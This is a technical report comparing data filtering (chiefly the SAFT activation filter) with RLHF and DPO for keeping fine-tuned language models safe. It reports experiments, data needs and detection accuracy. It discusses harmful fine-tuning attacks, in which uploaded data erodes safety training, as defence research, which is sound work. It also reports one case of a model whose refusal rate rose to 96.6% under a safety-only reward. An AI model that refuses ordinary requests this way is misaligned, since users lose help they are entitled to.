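# Filtering harmful fine-tuning data versus RLHF with preference labels: what data each needs and what each gives up

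## Two ways to keep a fine-tuned model from harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a much smaller dataset than the one it was first trained on, to give it a task, a format or a manner of answering. It can also make the model behave worse. If some of the data shows an assistant helping with a crime, for example, the model may start to help with crimes too. Two well-known ways to prevent this are filtering the data and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Filtering means finding the harmful examples and deleting them before training. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred. The usual argument for filtering is that it works on unlabelled data, whereas RLHF needs preference labels, which cost money and depend on the labellers' judgement.

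### Samples and supervised fine-tuning

After pretraining, its first, very large round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what a user wants. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model receives a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

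Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to keep a model from harmful behaviour. The developer collects samples, each a prompt paired with a response, and trains the model to make each response more probable after its prompt. Lambert explains that developers usually exclude the prompt's words from the training loss, so the model learns to produce only the responses. A prompt asking how to steal a car therefore does no damage by itself. The sample is useful if the response is a refusal and harmful if it gives working instructions. SFT cannot distinguish between these samples because it trains the model to imitate every response in the dataset.

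### Why the data is mixed

Much of the data developers want to use comes from real conversations. *WildChat* (2024) collected a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and fine-tuning a model on the raw collection produced a strong chatbot. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared online. But people ask chatbots for all sorts of things, and some of the answers are bad. *ToxicChat* (2023) sampled traffic from Vicuna's public demo, labelled it by hand, and found that 7.22% of the interactions were toxic.

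Later collections show rates of the same order. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had published as links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' turns and 3.2% of the chatbots' turns. The paper cites 6.05% and 5.18% for *WildChat*, and 3.08% and 4.12% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations. These figures depend on the detector. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 4.1% of the users' turns in *ShareChat* but only 1.6% of the chatbots' turns. On all five platforms, chatbots' replies were more toxic in conversations where users were more toxic. This matters for fine-tuning because the model learns from the replies.

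*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) describes a developer who trains a conversational agent on exchanges scraped from social media, which include hate speech and misinformation as well as ordinary conversation.

In other cases the data belongs to a customer. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which they train their own model on a dataset the customer uploads and host the result. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish customers who upload harmful samples on purpose from those who never checked their data, and consider the second group more common. Microsoft screens data uploaded to Azure for this reason. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer receives a list of the harmful categories found. This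 screen is less selective than the filters discussed below because it rejects the whole dataset and leaves the customer to fix it.

Other samples contain nothing a reader would object to but still make the trained model more willing to answer harmful requests. This report calls them safety-degrading samples, to distinguish them from samples with harmful content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) names failed tool calls and very direct answers as possible sources. These samples complicate the rest of the comparison because people can't identify them by reading the data.

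### The contamination model

Choi and colleagues describe such a dataset with a formula borrowed from robust statistics, where Peter Huber introduced it in 1964 to study data with some bad observations in it:

P = λ P_harmful + (1 − λ) P_benign

The samples come from a distribution P, which is a mixture of a harmful distribution and a benign one. Each sample comes from the harmful distribution with probability λ, called the contamination ratio, and otherwise from the benign one. The developer sees each sample but not which distribution it came from.

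Take a dataset of 3,000 samples with λ = 0.3. About 900 of them are harmful and about 2,100 are fine, and nothing in the file marks which are which. These are the numbers of the most contaminated setting that Choi and colleagues tested; their other settings ran down to λ = 0.1. They built the datasets from BeaverTails, a public collection in which every question-and-answer pair already carries a label of harmful or benign, and left the labels out of the training data. At λ = 0.3 the dataset is a good deal dirtier than ordinary chat logs seem to be. If 3% of samples were harmful, which is roughly the rate of flagged turns in *ShareChat*, the same 3,000 samples would include about 90 bad ones. (Toxic language and harmful content are not the same thing, so this is only a rough guide.)

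Even a low ratio of harmful samples can be dangerous. According to *GradShield* (2026), a few passes over a small number of them can be enough to undo a model's safety training. The damage is also easy to miss. Choi and colleagues found that as the ratio (λ) rose, the model's answers became more harmful but their helpfulness hardly changed, so a developer who checked only helpfulness would not notice the problem.

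The formula is a simplification because it assigns every sample to one of two sources, with no category for mildly bad or disputed samples. It also doesn't define "harmful". *DataShield* (2026) applies the same formula to data that looks entirely harmless, where the first component stands for whatever weakens the model's safety. Finding the 900 samples is a very different task in that case.

### Filtering: score, delete, train

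A filter gives every sample a filter score, which is meant to be higher for harmful samples. The developer picks a threshold, deletes every sample above it, and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. Filters differ mainly in how they compute the score. A filter could ask a language model whether each sample is harmful. Choi and colleagues instead compute the score from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it reads the sample.

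No filter separates harmful samples from good ones perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter deletes 700 harmful samples and 300 good ones from our 3,000. The remaining 2,000 still include 200 harmful samples, so the contamination ratio has dropped from 0.3 to 0.1. A lower threshold would remove more of those 200, but also more good data.

The balance also depends on λ, the share of harmful samples in the original data. At λ = 0.3, a filter that wrongly flags one benign sample in twenty loses about 105 benign samples, which is a small loss if it removes most of the 900 harmful ones. At λ = 0.03, the same filter loses about 145 benign samples, more than the 90 harmful samples in the data.

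Choi and colleagues consider their filter successful if a model trained on the filtered data has a lower harmfulness score than one trained on the whole dataset. The score is the percentage of a model's test responses that a separate classifier labels harmful. This is a modest standard, because a filtered model can meet it and still be less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

### RLHF: sample, compare, fit, train

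RLHF starts from the model's own answers instead of a dataset of responses to imitate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with 40 contractors as labellers.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses to each prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs. A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

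Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Nobody had to write an ideal answer to produce this label. Liu and colleagues see that as the main attraction of comparisons, because qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely have one correct response, but people can often tell which of two responses is better.

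The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model is a language model modified to output a single score for a prompt and response, and it is trained to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. It replaces the contractors in the last step, which generates more text than they could read. In that step, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none of which needed human labels. A penalty keeps the main model from moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data.

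Filtering removes harmful responses from the fine-tuning data, while RLHF can use them as the rejected responses in preference pairs, as evidence of what the model should avoid.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter alternative to RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps the preference pairs but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The developer trains the main model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of comparison. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the usual assumptions about how people choose, DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF. It takes less computation and much less engineering, but needs just as many preference labels.

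### Where the comparison comes from

Choi and colleagues first drew an explicit contrast between the two routes in October 2024, when they published their filter. They note that RLHF typically needs labelled preference data, which is laborious to collect and subjective because it relies on crowd workers' judgement. Their filter uses unlabelled data mixtures of the kind that arise naturally, so they write that it "imposes weaker data assumptions".

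Their paper states this claim among its definitions but does not test it. In the experiments, they compare the filter with training on everything, deleting samples at random, asking a language model for a yes or no on each sample, and a perfect filter that uses the true labels. They train no model on preferences, so they do not measure what RLHF would have achieved or given up on the same problem.

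The contrast is also narrower than it looks, because Choi and colleagues compare an automatic filter with a human labeller. They use the same two words, "labour-intensive" and "subjective", about people filtering data by hand. Preference labels can also come from a model (AI feedback), and someone still has to set an automatic filter's threshold. How much the two methods would differ if both were equally automated is still an open question.

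### Building safe behaviour and protecting it

The comparison can also mislead because the two methods usually do different jobs. Huang and colleagues describe the normal order of work at a company that sells fine-tuning. The company first aligns its model, using SFT or RLHF to train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tunes the aligned model on a customer's data. RLHF is mostly used in the first stage and filtering in the second. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, makes the same division, and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists Choi and colleagues' filter among the defences for the second stage. *Surgery* (2026) describes the purpose of such defences as preserving the alignment a model already has.

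InstructGPT is a clear example of RLHF teaching a model safer behaviour. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict web text, and after RLHF it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Filtering a fine-tuning set could not be relied on for the same improvement, because filtering only removes samples. If the remaining samples contain no refusals, a model that never refused will not learn to refuse from them.

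The filter experiments of Choi and colleagues are an equally clear example of the second job, because the filter was protecting the results of earlier RLHF. One of the two models they fine-tuned was the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already put through five rounds of RLHF, by Lambert's count.

The division is not strict. Huang and colleagues note that the second stage can use RLHF too, and some developers filter the pretraining text before any alignment. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering toxic content out of the web text that they mixed into the last step of RLHF.

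The two methods are only partly substitutes. A developer has to choose between them only when it has an aligned model and a mixed dataset, and can either clean the data first or train on all of it and then repair the model with another round of preference training. According to Huang and colleagues, providers usually do not repeat the alignment because it is too expensive to do for every customer's request and may reduce the performance on the customer's task that the fine-tuning was meant to improve. Cost matters much less to a developer who fine-tunes one model once, but the possible loss of performance still applies.

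## What data each method needs

A developer with an aligned model and a mixed dataset can rule out some methods by looking at the data. A chat log usually has one response per prompt and no mark to show whether the response was good. A filter can work with such a log, but DPO can't because it needs preference pairs. Some logs also include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which suit methods such as *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, that learn from single responses marked good or bad.

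Some filters also need the model's activations or gradients. A sample's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights. A developer who only rents the model through an API usually can't see activations or gradients. Some methods also assume that the model already refuses harmful requests.

| Method | Form of the data | Labels needed | Access to model internals, beyond training it | Must responses be on-policy? | What the starting model must already do |
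|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation filter | Single samples | None on most samples; about 100 labelled samples or reference prompts for setup | Activations | No | Represent harmful and harmless samples differently, and already behave safely |
| Classifier or LLM-judge filter | Single samples | No new ones if a suitable classifier exists; written instructions for an LLM judge | None | No | Nothing for the filter to work, but deletion won't teach it to refuse |
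| Gradient filter | Single samples | A reference set, from one harmful prompt to tens of thousands of unsafe responses | Gradients, sometimes from a smaller stand-in model | No | Refuse harmful requests, at least for *GradShield* |
| RLHF with a reward model | Preference pairs, then prompts alone | One preference label per pair | Probabilities of its responses | Yes in the last step; preferably for the pairs too | Give a better response at least some of the time |
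| DPO | Stored preference pairs | One preference label per pair | Probabilities of both responses | No, though it helps some models | Answer prompts sensibly; it need not refuse yet |
| Training on unpaired good/bad labels | Single samples | One good or bad mark per sample | Probabilities of each response | No | As for DPO |

### Who wrote the responses

The source of the responses matters more for preference pairs than for a filter, which can score any response. In his book chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a common assumption that the best pairs are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models write differently, so comparing another model's answers may not cover the mistakes that the model being trained makes. Lambert notes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented".

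RLHF meets the requirement in its last step, where the model answers the prompts itself. DPO usually trains on stored pairs, and the evidence on whether this makes it less effective is mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found on-policy pairs, which come from the model being trained, three times as effective as stored ones for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied responses to pick up a preference and benefits from high-quality ones only later.

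The pairs can even come from weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 0.4 points higher on average than it did with the preference data from Tülu 3, an open training recipe whose chosen responses were of much higher quality. The model learned from the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same idea. More supervised fine-tuning on answers from a strong outside model made the Olmo model worse, but pairing such answers with worse ones improved it. These gains in general ability and reasoning show that DPO can work with other models' responses, but not that such pairs are enough to make a model safe.

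### How far filters depend on labels

The samples that a filter scores don't need labels, but setting up the filter can require some labelled data. Choi and colleagues used 100 held-out labelled samples to help choose their filter's two settings, the threshold and the number of directions in the model's activations that count towards the score.

The same labels can serve more than one dataset. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 3,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, without knowing how many were harmful. They reused the 100 labelled BeaverTails samples to choose the settings. Filtering lowered the harmfulness score from 18.70 to 14.79. Deleting dialogues at random also lowered it, to 16.28, so only about 1.5 points of the 3.9-point improvement came from choosing which dialogues to delete.

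A hundred labels are also less useful when harmful samples are rare. If 30% of the dataset is harmful (λ = 0.3), a random hundred samples would include about 30 harmful ones. At 3% (λ = 0.03), they would include about three, which is too few to set a threshold with any confidence. To find 30, the developer would have to label about 1,000 samples.

*GradShield* is meant for companies that fine-tune models for customers, and it doesn't use a labelled validation set for each customer's data, which it calls "impractical". The method starts with a threshold based on the distribution of the scores, fine-tunes the model on the data left after filtering, and tests the result. If the model fails, the process is repeated with another threshold. Computing the scores requires only one harmful prompt as a reference. In a check with ten prompts, scores from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with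 the average from the other nine.

This moves the need for labels to the safety test. The test needs a set of harmful prompts and a way to tell a refusal from a harmful answer, and *GradShield* assumes the developer already has a reliable one. In the experiments, the test used 100 harmful questions, a list of refusal phrases and a GPT-4.1 judge.

Other filters need more reference examples. *DataShield* uses 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. *Follow the Gradient* depends on data that other people collected for RLHF. It compares each sample with 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset that also marks individual responses as safe or unsafe.

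Safety classifiers often involve even more labelling. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta took prompts from Anthropic's preference data, generated new answers with one of its own models, and had an in-house team label 13,997 prompts and responses. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM also started with Anthropic's prompts and had three people label each sample. Both companies discarded the original answers, so they did not reuse the preference labels.

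Model-made labels can replace much of this work. *WildGuard* (2024) used GPT-4 to label 9,491 prompts, again mostly from Anthropic's data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the label of each unlabelled sample, with a small hand-labelled set as a reference. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) still used human annotators from a data-service company, who had to pass an exam before they could start.

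An LLM judge needs only instructions from the person using it, but how it scores harm depends partly on its earlier safety training, which required data. *Follow the Gradient* tested a judge as a baseline, giving Qwen 3 8B a detailed rubric and asking it to score every sample from 0 to 5.

The same is true of the models whose activations a filter reads. The Llama 2 chat model in Choi and colleagues' experiments got much of its safety from RLHF. Their other model, Vicuna, had no preference training, but it was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

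Filters need few new labels, but they depend on labels that someone has already paid for. Needing few new labels helps a developer with a small budget, but preference training can reuse old labels too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran DPO on pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF without buying new human labels. Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. However, a filter can apply a general idea of harm to any dataset, while preference labels may lose some of their value when the responses come from a different model.

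### What must be there already

Filtering and RLHF rest on almost opposite assumptions about where good behaviour comes from. The assumption behind filtering is that the model or the remaining data already contains good behaviour, and that only the harmful samples threaten it.

Choi and colleagues tested this assumption with their perfect filter. At λ = 0.3, the harmfulness score fell from 40.9 to 32.0. Nearly a third of the model's test responses were still harmful, even though it had trained only on samples labelled benign. Choi and colleagues think that some of those samples also weaken safety. The remaining data may also have contained too few good answers to harmful questions.

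Some filters also need a safe model to compute their scores. *GradShield* checks whether training on a sample would make the model less likely to begin its answer to a harmful prompt with "I", as in "I cannot", and more likely to begin with "Sure". This check works only if the model normally refuses harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B began these answers with "I" every time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so about 85% of the time.

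*GradShield* also tested what happens when the scoring model is no longer safe. It fine-tuned one series of models on harmless data and another on a mixture that included harmful samples, used each model to filter the same dataset, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. When the filter had been tuned on harmless data, the final models stayed close to 1 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. When it had been tuned on the mixture, they became highly harmful, because the scores no longer separated harmful samples from harmless ones. A developer who has already fine-tuned on data that includes harmful samples therefore needs to go back to the original model before filtering.

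RLHF can start with an unsafe model, but it assumes that the model sometimes produces a better response and that a judge can recognise it. The second assumption is often reasonable because, as Lambert notes, judging an answer is easier than writing one.

The Qwen team used their safety classifier as the reward for reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model first answered each harmful prompt eight times, and the team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. When the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", answers with the same verdict get the same reward and can't be ranked.

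Suppose the model answers a prompt safely with probability p. If its answers are independent, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5 this is less than 1%. At p = 0.1 it is about 43%, and at p = 0.01 about 92%. A model that almost never refuses would thus give the team very little usable data. Qwen3-4B was in a much better position, since without its step-by-step thinking mode it scored 47.5% or 64.7% for safety before the training, depending on the judge.

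The judge also has to assess everything the developer cares about. When the Qwen team rewarded only safety, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The rate fell to 5.3% when the team added a penalty for refusals and a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. A filter needs only a harm label, which was not enough for this training.

DPO doesn't require the model being trained to write the better response, because a different model or a person can write it. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safety behaviour had been deliberately removed, so the training had to restore it. But because these models had once learned to refuse, they may have been easier to teach than models that never had.

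### One harmful prompt in three forms

Choi and colleagues report two models' answers to a question about how to burn down a building and make it look like an accident. The model trained on unfiltered data produced instructions, while the one trained on filtered data produced a warning that arson is a serious crime. A developer could encounter such questions and answers in any of three forms.

A single sample might contain a question and a set of instructions answering it, with no label. Any of the filters can score this sample and delete it if the score is high enough. RLHF can use the question, but it ignores the stored answer and has the model write new ones for a judge to compare. DPO can't use the sample until someone adds a second answer to compare with the first, and KTO can't use it until someone marks the answer as good or bad.

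Deleting the sample also discards a useful question. *GR-SAP* (2026) used a safety classifier to find unsafe responses in synthetic safety data, then rewrote them and kept the samples. Models trained on the rewritten samples were safer than models trained with the unsafe samples removed. In this example, the developer would replace the instructions with a refusal and train on that, which requires a good refusal but no preference label.

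If **a sample has a harm label**, the developer can delete it without using a filter. The labeled sample can also help set a filter's threshold for the rest of the data, or join the filter's reference set. KTO can train on the sample directly as an undesirable response. It also needs desirable responses, but *SLIME* (2026) notes that KTO can cope with extreme imbalance between the two groups, which suits data where few samples are harmful. DPO and an ordinary RLHF reward model still can't train on the sample, because they need a second answer to compare it with. For RLHF, though, the label could help train a safety classifier that serves as the reward, as in the Qwen experiment.

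A **preference pair** contains both answers, with the warning marked as chosen and the instructions as rejected. DPO and a reward model can use the pair as it is. For KTO, the developer can split it into one desirable and one undesirable response. *KTO* reports results at least as good as DPO's on pairs split this way.

A filter can't safely treat the pair as two labelled samples, because "chosen" only means better than the alternative. The warning in this example is clearly the better answer, but a developer might not want a model to imitate it, because it goes on to suggest consulting a professional so that the burning is done "safely and legally".

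In real preference data, the chosen response is often unsafe or the rejected one safe. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, often because labellers had rejected them for being unhelpful. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which required the same kind of harm label that a filter uses.

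## Removing openly harmful samples

SAFT (Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning) is an early filtering method from Choi and colleagues, who tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters each. Its steps are simple enough to work through by hand.

### How SAFT scores a sample

The activations of one layer at one point in a text form an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. SAFT relies on harmful samples having unusual embeddings. It has five steps:

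1. Run every sample through the model and record one embedding, z, from a middle layer, at the point where the response begins.
2. Subtract the average embedding from each one, so that the points are centred on zero.
3. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction in which the points spread out most. This direction is v₁.
4. Give each sample the filter score s = ⟨z, v₁⟩², the square of its distance from zero along v₁.
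5. Delete every sample with a score above the threshold τ, and fine-tune the model on the rest.

v₁ is the vector of length 1 that maximizes the sum of all the scores. Choi and colleagues needed labels only to choose the settings, not to find v₁.

Here is an invented example with four samples and only two numbers per embedding. The average embedding is (2, 2).

| Sample | Embedding | After centring | Score |
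|---|---|---|---|
| A (benign) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B (benign) | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| C (benign) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| D (harmful) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | 8 |

The centred points spread out most along the diagonal, so v₁ is about (0.71, 0.71). Sample D lies 2 × 0.71 + 2 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83 along this direction, so its score is 2.83² ≈ 8. A threshold of 5 would remove D and keep the other three.

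SAFT can also use several directions. It then takes the k directions with the most spread and averages the squared distances along them.

### When the top direction does not track harm

The calculation finds the biggest difference in the data, whether or not it relates to harm. Suppose a dataset has two recipes at (3, −1), two programming answers at (−3, −1) and one harmful sample at (0, 4). These points are already centred and spread out more horizontally than vertically, so v₁ is horizontal and separates recipes from programming. Each harmless sample scores 9 and the harmful one scores 0, so the filter would delete the harmless samples first.

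The filter's accuracy also depends on the contamination ratio λ, the fraction of samples that are harmful. Suppose the harmful and benign samples form two tight clusters a distance D apart. After centring, the benign cluster is λD from zero and the harmful cluster is (1 − λ)D from zero. At λ = 0.3, the benign samples score 0.09D² and the harmful samples score 0.49D², so the filter can separate them. At λ = 0.5 the scores are equal, and above that the filter deletes the benign cluster instead.

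When harmful samples are rare, v₁ may not point towards them. The gap between the clusters contributes λ(1 − λ)D² to the spread of the data, which is 0.21D² at λ = 0.3 but only about 0.03D² at λ = 0.03. A difference in topic or language could easily contribute more.

Harm may also not correspond to a single direction in a model's embeddings. *HoloAegis* (2026) tested another embedding-based detector on BeaverTails and measured its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful sample scores higher than a random benign one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The detector averaged about 0.89 within single kinds of harm, such as violence, but only 0.77 on the whole dataset. The paper attributes most of the difference to the mixture of harms.

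SAFT's AUROC was 0.69 with one direction, 0.67 with four and 0.58 with sixteen. Choi and colleagues conclude that a few directions are enough to represent harm. Even the best direction separates the samples only moderately well.

A less obvious weakness is that SAFT records the embedding at the start of the response. These models process text from left to right, so that embedding reflects the question and almost nothing of the answer. Choi and colleagues chose this point because it separated the samples better than the end of the response did. But if one sample answers a question about arson with instructions and another refuses to answer the same question, the two get nearly the same score. SAFT would probably keep both or delete both, even though the model should learn from the refusal.

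This matters less on BeaverTails than it might elsewhere, because its questions reveal a lot about whether a sample is harmful. In *HoloAegis*, detection from questions had an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.899 from responses. The gap was widest for illegal acts, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) also classified BeaverTails samples fairly well from the questions alone, but did better with the responses.

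### What happened to the trained models

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B for four epochs on 3,000 BeaverTails samples at five contamination ratios. The Llama 2 harmfulness scores below are averages of three runs.

| Data used for fine-tuning | 10% harmful | 15% harmful | 20% harmful | 25% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
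| What is left after asking the model about each sample | 35.2 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| What is left after random removal | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| What is left after SAFT | 27.6 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

The largest relative improvement was at λ = 0.25, where SAFT lowered the score from 39.9 to 28.8 (27.8%). SAFT also made Vicuna less harmful at every ratio. For Llama 2 at λ = 0.3, the score fell in all 14 BeaverTails harm categories. It fell by almost half for terrorism and controversial political topics, and least for privacy violations.

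Random removal is the most important comparison in the table. When samples are deleted and the number of passes stays the same, the model takes fewer training steps and stays closer to its safe starting point. A filter could therefore seem to work without detecting harmful samples. To check for this, Choi and colleagues deleted as many samples at random as SAFT had deleted. The harmfulness score fell at every ratio, even though the harmful share of the data stayed about the same.

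At λ = 0.3, random removal lowered the score by 3.4 points and SAFT lowered it by 11.3, so about 30% of SAFT's improvement did not depend on detecting harmful samples. At the other ratios, this share was between about a sixth and a third. The rest of the improvement, 7.9 points at λ = 0.3, came from choosing the right samples to remove.

### How many harmful samples were left

With one direction at λ = 0.3, 53.97% of the samples SAFT deleted were harmful (its precision), and it deleted 58.89% of all the harmful samples (its recall).

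SAFT deleted about 530 of the dataset's 900 harmful samples (0.5889 × 900). If these were 53.97% of all deletions, it deleted about 982 samples in total (530 / 0.5397), including 452 benign ones. That left 2,018 samples, of which 370, or 18.3%, were harmful.

| Filter at λ = 0.3 | Harmful samples removed | Benign samples removed | Samples left | Harmful share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
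| Random removal (expected) | 295 | 687 | 2,018 | 30.0% |
| SAFT with one direction | 530 | 452 | 2,018 | 18.3% |
| SAFT with four directions | 680 | 889 | 1,431 | 15.4% |
| Perfect removal by the labels | 900 | 0 | 2,100 | 0% |

SAFT performed clearly better than chance, but it missed about 40% of the harmful samples and deleted more than 20% of the benign ones.

### How SAFT could beat perfect removal

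Surprisingly, removing every harmful sample gave a harmfulness score of 32.0, higher than SAFT's 29.6. The model trained on the full dataset at λ = 0.1 scored 35.2, which is just as puzzling because that dataset had only 300 harmful samples, fewer than the 370 that SAFT left behind at λ = 0.3. The number of samples labelled harmful can't explain these results by itself.

Choi and colleagues think SAFT also removes some samples that are labelled benign but weaken the model's safety. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training a model on the 452 benign samples that SAFT deleted.

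SAFT mostly scores the question, which could also contribute. It may delete many alarming questions whatever their answers. The model would then train on few samples about dangerous topics and might keep more of its existing refusals on them. Perfect removal keeps every answer labelled benign, including half-hearted answers to bad questions.

Dataset size explains little of the gap, because perfect removal left 2,100 samples and SAFT left about 2,018. Chance could explain more of the 2.4-point gap. SAFT's standard deviation over three runs was 0.8 at this ratio but 1.9 at λ = 0.15, and Choi and colleagues give no standard deviation for perfect removal.

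*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) measured a harmfulness score of 30.9 for Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning. It used the same kind of classifier, though only half of its test prompts came from BeaverTails. If the starting score was similar in Choi and colleagues' experiment, both SAFT and perfect removal left the model about as harmful as it was before fine-tuning. Most of the remaining harmful responses would then come from the original model or from the classifier's mistakes, and a difference of 2.4 points would mean little.

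The same paper tested SAFT on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, after adding harmful data. Llama 2's scores were:

| Share of harmful data | Everything | SAFT | Safe examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.4 | 34.1 | 27.7 |
| 15% | 43.8 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| 25% | 47.4 | 37.6 | 32.2 |

SAFT helped at every level but did not bring the model back to 30.9. Adding safe answers to harmful requests worked better than deleting samples. These results come from a paper promoting a rival method, and the tests used SAFT's default settings, so a more careful setup might have done better. They are still a useful check on the original result because Alpaca covers many more topics than BeaverTails.

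### Moving the threshold

Choi and colleagues also raised the threshold by 5%, 7% and 20%, and SAFT then deleted fewer samples, but with higher precision. When they lowered it far enough to discard more than half of the data, the harmfulness score fell to 26.31.

To get this improvement, filtering deleted more than half of the 3,000 samples. Only 900 were harmful, so more than 600 of the deleted samples were benign. Some of the improvement probably came from training on less data, as it did with random removal.

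Using four directions instead of one had a similar effect. SAFT removed 150 more harmful samples but also 437 more benign ones, and the harmful share of the remaining data fell only from 18.3% to 15.4%.

Choi and colleagues report that these deletions hardly affected helpfulness, but their measure of helpfulness is weak. For the test questions labelled benign, they compared the model's answers with the reference answers in BeaverTails, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity. A good answer can score badly because it differs from the reference, and a reference answer labelled benign is harmless but not necessarily good.

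The methods' scores also barely differ. At λ = 0.3, SAFT and random removal had the same BLEURT score (0.526) and the same ROUGE-L score (0.147). In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a harmless toilet prank, and the model trained after SAFT lists nearly the same ideas several times. An average similarity score might not reflect this repetition, which a user would notice.

In the Alpaca test, SAFT lowered BLEURT slightly, from 0.516 to 0.489, when 5% of the data was harmful. A developer fine-tuning for a particular task would learn more from testing the model on that task than from BLEURT. Losing 452 good samples may not matter in a general chat dataset, but it could if they include most of the examples of a rare skill.

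### Asking the model itself

For comparison, Choi and colleagues asked the model they were about to fine-tune, "Is the following data sample harmful to use for fine-tuning?" and deleted every sample for which it answered yes.

At λ = 0.3, this filtering barely lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score, from 40.9 to 40.5, and the model's answers identified harmful samples less accurately than random choice. Vicuna answered yes to most samples, which left too little data for a meaningful test.

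Choi and colleagues conclude that prompting a model directly is unreliable and that its activations contain more information than its answers. This holds for the two models and the question they tested, but both models date from 2023, and the question confusingly asks about fine-tuning rather than whether the response is harmful. Newer classifiers and larger judges do much better.

### What current classifiers catch

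Researchers usually summarise a classifier's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. SAFT's F1 at λ = 0.3 was 56.3. Flagging every sample as harmful would score 46.2, with 100% recall and 30% precision.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 safety classifiers on BeaverTails responses. F1 ranged from 25.2 for ShieldGemma 2B to 86.7 for Qwen3Guard 4B, with WildGuard at 84.1 and Llama Guard 4 at 69.8. These scores are not directly comparable with SAFT's because F1 depends on the share of harmful samples in the test, but the best classifiers are clearly far more accurate than SAFT.

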